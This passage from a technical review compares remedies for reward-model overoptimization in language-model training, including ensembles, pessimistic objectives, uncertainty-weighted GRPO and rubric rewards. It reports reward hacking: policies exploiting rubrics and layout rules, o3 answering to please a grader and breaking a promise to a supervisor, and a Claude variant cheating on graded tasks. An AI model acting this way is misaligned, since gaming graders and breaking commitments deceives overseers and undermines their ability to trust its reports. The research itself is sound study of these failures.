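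Uncertainty alone does not justify caution. The same paper derives an optimistic version, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over the possible rewards. This version gives the disputed response 2.94 points at β = 0.25. A developer who trusted p and wanted the highest expected reward would use the mean, since the policy's objective is linear in the reward. The argument for pessimism is that optimization selects for responses that the ensemble overrates, and p is least trustworthy for those.

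### Ensembles tested against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, the researchers kept these labels unchanged, and in another they flipped a random 25% to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. Only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data differed.

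The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean rule did with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it and barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, and the policy then performed much worse. An ensemble is therefore useful partly because it lets developers use a smaller KL penalty. The main PPO comparison averaged three training runs, but most of the others used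 one.

Disagreement among the reward models helps explain the result. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when a policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance rule at λ = 0.1. Training on the mean moved the policy toward responses that some of the models overrated. Ensembles of four or five models worked about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The gains persisted when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

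However, random label flips are a favourable test for an ensemble. They have no pattern, so the errors they cause are likely to vary between reward models, whereas biases shared by real raters can cause the same errors across the ensemble.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human comparisons for summarization and helpful dialogue. They evaluated the policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human data and, for their largest ensembles, also with a prompted PaLM 2 model not trained on those data. They had no gold reward model to define the right answer, and no human raters judged the results.

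They compared ensembles of five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model with ensembles of five that had each been pretrained separately. In best-of-64 summarization with their largest reward models, the T5 judge rated the selected summary above the supervised model's 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining. The corresponding figures for best-of-32 dialogue were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. With PaLM 2 as the judge, separate pretraining also did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

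Reinforcement learning moved the policies further from the supervised model and exposed the limits of all three options. The table shows the T5 judge's average score for dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models (220 million parameters). Both ensembles used the mean rule.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Ensemble, shared pretraining | Ensemble, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
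| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, using an ensemble made little difference. As the penalty weakened, results with a single reward model dropped sharply first, but both ensembles eventually got worse too. With larger reward models, the T5 judge's scores for separately pretrained ensembles kept rising over the range tested. PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's, probably because the T5 judge had learned some of the same errors as the reward models from the same comparisons.

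Separate pretraining also failed to remove exploits that every reward model scored highly, such as excessive lists and longer summaries. After training on an ensemble, the longest sequence that a summary shared with the original post doubled in length. In comparisons, people only slightly preferred such copying. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy alone, ensembles gave only small improvements, and separate pretraining hardly helped. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models led policies to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

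The choice of rule mattered less here than in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiment. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. For the best-of-64 summaries, the separately pretrained ensemble's win rate was 90.0% with the mean and 88.3% with the minimum. The more cautious rules had a slight advantage only with the smallest reward models, where the minimum reached 72.7% and the mean 72.1%. Coste and colleagues also used small reward models, and many of their labels were wrong. Cautious rules seem to help most when individual models make large errors that the others do not share.

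### Averaging weights instead of scores

WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models into one, which avoids the compute needed to run a full ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) is intended to make scores more reliable on responses unlike the training data.

If the reward models share a frozen backbone and differ only in a linear final layer, averaging their weights gives exactly the mean of their scores. The disputed response would get 2.2, and the output wouldn't show that one model had scored it −1. When the earlier layers also differ, the averaged network's score can differ from the mean, but it is still a single number. Developers gain a more robust reward model but lose the information about disagreement that the minimum and variance rules need. They could keep the original models to flag doubtful responses, but they would then be back to running all of them.

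Weight averaging is also hard to combine with the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, which came from pretraining the reward models separately. They note that researchers had tried weight averaging only on models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Separately pretrained networks generally do not store the same features in the same places, so averaging their weights would not produce a working model. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated experiments, weight averaging also did worse than the mean and minimum with the larger reward models.

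### Pessimism over a whole batch

The minimum rule can use a different reward model as the worst case for each response. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too cautious, because a single true reward function applies to every response. Suppose one answer in a batch is 50 words longer than a reference answer, another is 50 words shorter, and the data don't show whether an extra 50 words should add or subtract a point. A penalty on each response would deduct a point from both. But in either case, one answer gains a point and the other loses one, so the batch's average reward is the same.

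Their method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), uses the worst plausible reward function for the batch average. With θ̂ for the fitted weights of the reward model's final layer, it maximizes

g · θ̂ − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. M summarizes the embeddings in the preference data, and b sets the size of the set of plausible weights. This is essentially Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic rule, applied during PPO training. The batch deduction can never exceed the average of separate deductions for the same responses. It also allows an overrated answer to one prompt to be offset by an underrated answer to another, so it protects average quality more than the quality of any single answer.

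In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, they trained 7-billion-parameter policies without a KL penalty. The policies were trained against a reward model for which 30% of the training labels were deliberately wrong. The gold score eventually fell under PPO but stayed high under AdvPO. For the main test, they trained reward models on human preferences and used a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. If the two results conflicted or GPT-4 rated the pair a tie, three people decided by majority vote.

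The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses in percent, and the rest are ties. The dialogue results cover 200 prompts, and the summarization results cover 100.

| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| PPO with the same uncertainty estimate, penalizing each response | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
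| PPO with three 3-billion-parameter reward models, penalizing each response | 43.0 to 30.5 | 77 to 20 |
| PPO with five LoRA reward models, penalizing each response | 65.5 to 19.0 | 84 to 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but the reference responses seem to account for much of its advantage on summaries. When PPO used them too, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16, with a standard error of about 10. Zhang and colleagues also used different rules to decide when to stop training. They chose the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward-model score on validation prompts, which favours overoptimized policies, while for AdvPO they looked for a high score without a continuing rise in uncertainty. Some of the benefit may therefore come from stopping at a better time, which developers could also do with ordinary PPO.

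The LoRA ensemble did worst, but *UMM-RM* cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads on a shared backbone.

### Reducing the weight of uncertain scores

Uncertainty is also useful in GRPO, where one inflated score affects the training signal for every response in its group. Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A reward model gives 8 points to a concise, useful answer and 20 to a long one padded with buzzwords and bold text. The group's mean is 9, so the useful answer gets a negative advantage of −0.15, while the padded one gets 1.66.

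Their remedy starts from the width of each response's conformal interval. They convert the width into a noise variance, vᵢ, and subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores. The remainder, S, estimates how much the true rewards vary. The new advantage is

[S / (S + vᵢ)] · (rᵢ − mean) / √S.

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the other three. The variance of the four scores is about 44, so S is about 18. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the useful answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, because the inflated score still counts fully toward the mean. Training would reinforce the padding less but discourage the useful answer slightly more. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the mean as well would address this.

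The method is more promising when scores are nearly tied. If they vary no more than noise would explain, S is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, whereas ordinary GRPO would enlarge the random differences between scores.

Pan and colleagues appear to make an error when they convert the interval's width to a variance. A normal distribution's 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but they divide the full width by 1.645, which makes their noise variance four times too large. Their method may also discount accurate scores where a wide interval reflects disagreement among raters. They did not train policies with the new advantages in their experiments.

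Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the score unchanged and make the KL penalty depend on its variance, σ²:

maximize E[r(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The penalty for raising a response's probability is then larger when its score is uncertain. If two responses have equal scores and equal reference probabilities, but their scores have variances of 1 and 4, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives the more certain response 74% of the time.

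The paper's formula for the optimum, π_ref · exp(r/(βσ²)) divided by its sum, does not solve this problem. The derivation divides the objective by σ² as if σ² were the same for every response. In the example, the formula assigns the more certain response a probability of 82% if both responses score 2, but only 18% if both score −2. Preference scores have no natural zero, so lowering both scores by the same amount should make no difference. The experiments do not rely on the formula because they train on the objective itself.

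Banerjee and colleagues also prove that accounting for variance lowers the chance of doing worse than the reference policy in a related problem with a quadratic limit on the policy's movement. They assume that every score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of known variance, so the result doesn't cover errors shared across similar responses.

To measure that risk, they trained 80 policies with each method, an unusually large number. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on the mean of ten reward heads and used a separate, larger reward model as the true reward. Ordinary PPO produced a policy worse than the reference 29% of the time, compared with 5% for the variance-aware version. The variance-aware method made results more consistent, but its average reward was 0.34 against 0.31 for PPO, a difference that chance could easily explain.

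Their other experiments, with Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, are less informative about human preferences. They asked Gemini and DeepSeek models for a range of likely ratings of a text's aesthetic value. They used random values from that range as the training reward and its midpoint as the true reward. The errors were therefore centred on the true reward, with a known variance, as the theory assumes. The risk of doing worse than the reference fell in all six combinations of policy and judge, by between 5 and 29 percentage points, while average rewards again barely changed.

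The benefit depended on how much uncertainty differed between responses. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the variances differed less. Rewards varied 4.5 times as much across ordinary PPO policies as across variance-aware ones with the wide scale, but only 1.8 times as much with the narrow scale.

### Best-of-N with a penalty for unfamiliar responses

Best-of-N selection can use uncertainty without changing the policy at all. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique that reinforcement learning researchers use to encourage exploration. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network, and its errors show which situations are unfamiliar. Exploration methods reward those errors, whereas Yu and colleagues penalize them:

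1. Sample ordinary responses from the language model.
2. Train a small predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features for those responses.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predicted and actual features.
4. Select the candidate with the highest reward-model score minus λ times this error.

The predictor needs no preference labels. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, so what counts as an ordinary response stays fixed. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* instead limits how far the selected responses can move from the model's usual distribution. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not they are likely to exploit the reward model.

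They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems and trained the predictor only on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. They measured success by whether the answers were correct, so these results do not depend on a gold reward model or a language-model judge. Each cell of the table gives the highest accuracy over all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

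| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. It also helped on the other two benchmarks, although the predictor had not been trained on their problems. On those two, however, the penalty worked better without the reward model, which suggests that the reward model's scores were making results worse. A stronger reward model would provide a harder test of whether the penalty still helps when the scores are useful.

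On GSM8K, a predictor trained on the reward model's features reached 81.0% at N = 512 with the best weighting, while one trained on a random network's features reached only 74.9%. The reward model's features probably make it easier to recognize the kinds of unusual response that affect its score.

Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, with an advantage that grows at least as fast as √log N. The proof requires strong conditions on the reward model and the predictor. In practice, familiarity is a useful guide only if the language model's ordinary responses are reasonably good. If it usually gets a problem wrong, the familiar answer is wrong, and a correct one can lose points for being unusual.

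## Evidence from large-scale language model training

Most experiments on these remedies used policies of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Technical reports on the training of much larger models show which remedies their developers chose. But a new model usually differs from its predecessor in data, size and training, and developers seldom train the same model with and without a single method. Their choices are therefore evidence that a method is practical at scale, but only weak evidence that it improved the model.

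### From preference models to checked answers

Some large developers have used versions of these remedies. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) through repeated rounds of preference collection. It also supplemented the DPO objective with a supervised loss on the chosen responses, the same kind of term that RPO derives from pessimism. Google trained Gemma 3 (2025) against reward models with averaged weights, as in WARM. Both releases also used new data and new base models, so we can't tell from their quality what either method contributed.

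Since 2023, developers have relied much less on reward models fitted to human comparisons. In mathematics and coding, a program now checks the answer against a known solution or runs tests. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For open-ended tasks, developers often write a rubric, and a language model judges whether the response meets each criterion.

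According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek left neural reward models out of the reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, partly because it expected the policy to exploit them in large-scale training. It also gave up on models that score each step of a solution, partly because they would need continual retraining. Joint training would have kept such models up to date, but it requires the retraining that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

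Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes closer to joint training. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025) describes a joint stage of reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, the model acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, grading its responses against rubrics. Moonshot keeps updating the critic during training, using the policy's latest responses to tasks that do have checkable answers. The critic therefore gets outside information, which R2M lacks, but only about tasks such as mathematics and code, and training on these tasks may not make it better at judging a research report.

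*GLM-5* (2026) describes combining three rewards for general tasks: fixed rules, learned reward models that score a whole response, and generative reward models that write an evaluation. Its developers consider the learned scores efficient and consistent but easier to exploit, and the written evaluations harder to exploit but noisier. They combine the rewards to balance these weaknesses, not to measure uncertainty from disagreement between them. They also train on expert human responses, because optimizing on model-written text tends to make answers verbose and formulaic. The description of this mixture includes no test of what each part adds.

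In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), human-style preferences still supply the reward for open-ended tasks. A generative reward model, trained on preference pairs with a loss like the Bradley-Terry loss, compares each response with a fixed reference response. The reward is the estimated probability that the response wins. Fabricated citations and overconfident claims receive zero reward, so the policy would gain nothing from invented citations that the check catches. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports one ablation, in which using a model to check science and mathematics answers beat a standard rule-based checker by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. The ablation did not test the preference judge.

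DeepSeek-V4, which has up to 1.6 trillion parameters, uses one network as both policy and judge. Its developers dropped conventional reward models and used reinforcement learning to train the policy to judge as well as answer, much as URPO does on a small scale (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). They credit this with robust scoring and better performance from a small, varied set of human annotations, but their description of the method does not give the number of annotations or a comparison with a separate judge. The effect would also be hard to see in the released model because they later merged more than ten specialist models into it. They did this by training the final model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists on responses it generates itself.

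*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no changes to the training algorithm beyond established practice, and attributes essentially all of the gains over the previous release to larger, more varied and more easily checked training data and environments. This is evidence that better data helped, but it doesn't show what a different objective would have added.

Such reports give outsiders limited information. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that developers often document these practices only partly.

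### How policies exploit rules and rubrics

A policy can exploit written rules, not just a learned reward model. *CogEvol* (2026) describes training a model to make slides, with 60% of the reward from a vision-language model's rating and 40% from layout rules. The rules went through five versions, each correcting something the policy had just learned to exploit. For example, when the policy began imitating charts with styled text, which the chart rules didn't cover, the developers added a penalty for fake charts. This process resembles iterated RLHF with programmers in place of raters, and it has the same limitation that each correction comes only after somebody notices the exploit.

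Rubrics cover qualities that fixed rules can't, but they also depend on a judge. In the simplest form, the reward is

R = Σ w_k · m_k / Σ w_k,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and m_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for citing a source and 2 for mentioning side effects. A response that only gives the correct dose earns 0.5. Adding an invented citation raises this to 0.8 if the judge doesn't check whether the source exists. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls such credit vacuous. It tests for the problem by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

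*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a large mismatch in medical answers. Training with a rubric made the answers cover more of the expected material but meet fewer of a separate set of physician criteria. The table shows the change from the model before this training, in percentage points, as scored by two language models.

| Judge | Coverage | Physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge | +17.7 | −8.2 |
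| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 | −28.1 |

The gain was larger and the loss smaller under the related judge. On the physician criteria, Doubao-lite counted a criterion as met when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not in 27.5% of cases for the untrained model and 44% to 46% after training, across three training runs. Any general difference in strictness would already appear in the first figure, so the increase suggests that training moved the policy toward answers that Doubao-lite overrates. Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold scores diverged similarly. A stricter judge would not have solved the whole problem, because coverage rose and scores on the physician criteria fell under both judges. Neither judge was a physician, so the size of the loss remains uncertain.

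Developers can also revise a rubric during training. *RuACT* (2026) addresses criteria that every response in a group already meets. Such a criterion adds the same amount to each score, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so it has no effect on training. This is the low-variance problem that Razin and colleagues studied. The method works as follows:

1. A language model proposes narrower versions of the criterion, based on the prompt and the original wording but not on the policy's responses.
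2. The judge applies them to the current responses.
3. The method discards any version that all the responses meet or all of them fail, and keeps up to three of the rest.
4. The original criterion and the new ones share its original weight.

These revisions restore differences between scores, but the filter does not test whether those differences are correct. If a judge scored eight responses on a vague criterion by coin toss, the scores would vary 99% of the time and the criterion would pass the filter. But the filter would reject a sensible criterion that all eight responses failed. Revising rubrics this way makes the reward more informative only if the judge can apply the narrower criteria accurately.

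*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. This is to be expected if the errors are random. If a checker reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap is a fifth smaller than with a perfect checker, but correct answers still earn more. If the errors are consistent, however, a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts, as happened in Zhou's mathematics experiment.

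### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

Training can also change how much a policy's behaviour depends on information about the grader, the process that scores its outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues give an example from a late training version of OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. They call this tendency reward-seeking. The "beliefs" in the title are information about the grader that a model has picked up in training and acts on.

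To measure the tendency, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second set reversed the two preferences. The measure is

rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate of the style when the other authority prefers it.

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers contrast the grader's preference with the users' because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. They put the claims in training documents because a model may recognize a claim in its prompt as a test.

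They applied the method to versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the study, also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with about 300 samples per condition.

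| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before this fine-tuning, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. They had their largest effect when they described honesty as rewarded.

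Two checks support the measure. When the researchers trained models to please a particular authority, the method correctly identified that authority on short Python tasks. It also gave a larger gap, 86 points instead of 33, for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. But the method can't rule out other differences between the two sets of documents, and the trend comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate the trend on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, but did not find it. The increase in o3 may depend on the model or how OpenAI trained it.

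Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but refused harmful requests as often as the ordinary model. It complied with some harmful requests when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

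### Why a more accurate reward model would not remove reward-seeking

Suppose one policy does what its developers intend and another does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. If the reward model is perfect and both policies predict its scores correctly, they write the same responses to every training prompt. They get the same reward and the same KL penalty, so the training objective does not favour the first. The policies differ only where the grader is absent, has changed or seems to reward something else.

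None of the three remedies can distinguish these policies by their scores on the training prompts. New human labels would confirm that both sets of responses are good, a conservative objective would penalize both equally, and disagreement within an ensemble would reveal no errors because there are none. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against a specific misbehaviour may only teach the model what the grader rewards in that situation. Ordinary evaluations have the same weakness if the model treats them as graded tasks.

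A more accurate reward model would still help. When a grader overrates invented citations, a policy that does what the grader rewards scores higher than one that follows the developers' intentions, so training favours reward-seeking. Correcting the scores removes that advantage, but the two policies then score equally, and which one training produces depends on the model's starting tendencies and how quickly it learns each strategy.

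### Varied training and the spread of traits

Researchers have begun to study this mathematically, with tools from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's frequency = covariance(trait, weight) / average weight.

The weight is the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability before rescaling. Suppose 10% of responses have a trait, and an update gives them a weight of 1.2 and the others a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average weight is 1.02, so the trait's frequency rises to 11.8%. A trait can spread without causing higher reward if it is correlated with better responses. If no response has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread, however useful it would be. In simulations with a small policy, the equation tracked the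 traits closely.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. The aim is to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough, and the variety required roughly follows a power law.

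A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own shortcut with a starting weight of 1, while reward-seeking works in every environment but has a starting weight of one millionth. Each training step raises the weight of any strategy that would earn reward by 1%, and training lasts 2,000 steps. With one environment, both strategies grow by the same factor, so reward-seeking stays a million times rarer. With 100 environments, each shortcut grows for 20 steps, to 1.22, while reward-seeking grows for 2,000 steps, to about 440. Reward-seeking then accounts for more than 99% of the weight in every environment. This assumes that reward-seeking earns as much as each shortcut and carries over fully between environments, which may not hold in real training.

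The hypothesis matters in practice because DeepSeek attributes much of its recent progress to more varied training tasks and environments. The same variety could also make reward-seeking more likely, but given the null result on Olmo, the hypothesis needs testing on real models.

### Comparisons across the three families

Developers choosing a remedy would benefit most from an experiment that gave each type of remedy the same compute and number of human labels. Several experiments do part of this.

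Dai and colleagues compared conservative methods with ensembles, and Coste and colleagues combined the two, but neither experiment tested a method that collected new labels. Anthropic's 2022 experiment kept the number of comparisons equal but did not test whether an ensemble or a stricter penalty would help as much as newer responses. Wolf and colleagues used ensembles within iterated RLHF, where each round added labels.

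None of these experiments tests all three families with equal labels and compute. Such a test is hard to design because the methods use labels and compute differently. Suppose a team can collect 40,000 preference comparisons. Joint training might use them in four rounds of 10,000, while the other methods would use all 40,000 to train the first reward model. If every policy run is equally long, joint training uses about four times as much compute for policy training. Training the other methods' policies four times as long would equalize the compute but also encourage overoptimization. The team could instead use the extra compute for a larger reward model or a bigger ensemble, but which method performs best might depend on that choice. A fair test would therefore tune each method within the same total budget and have new raters judge the final policies.
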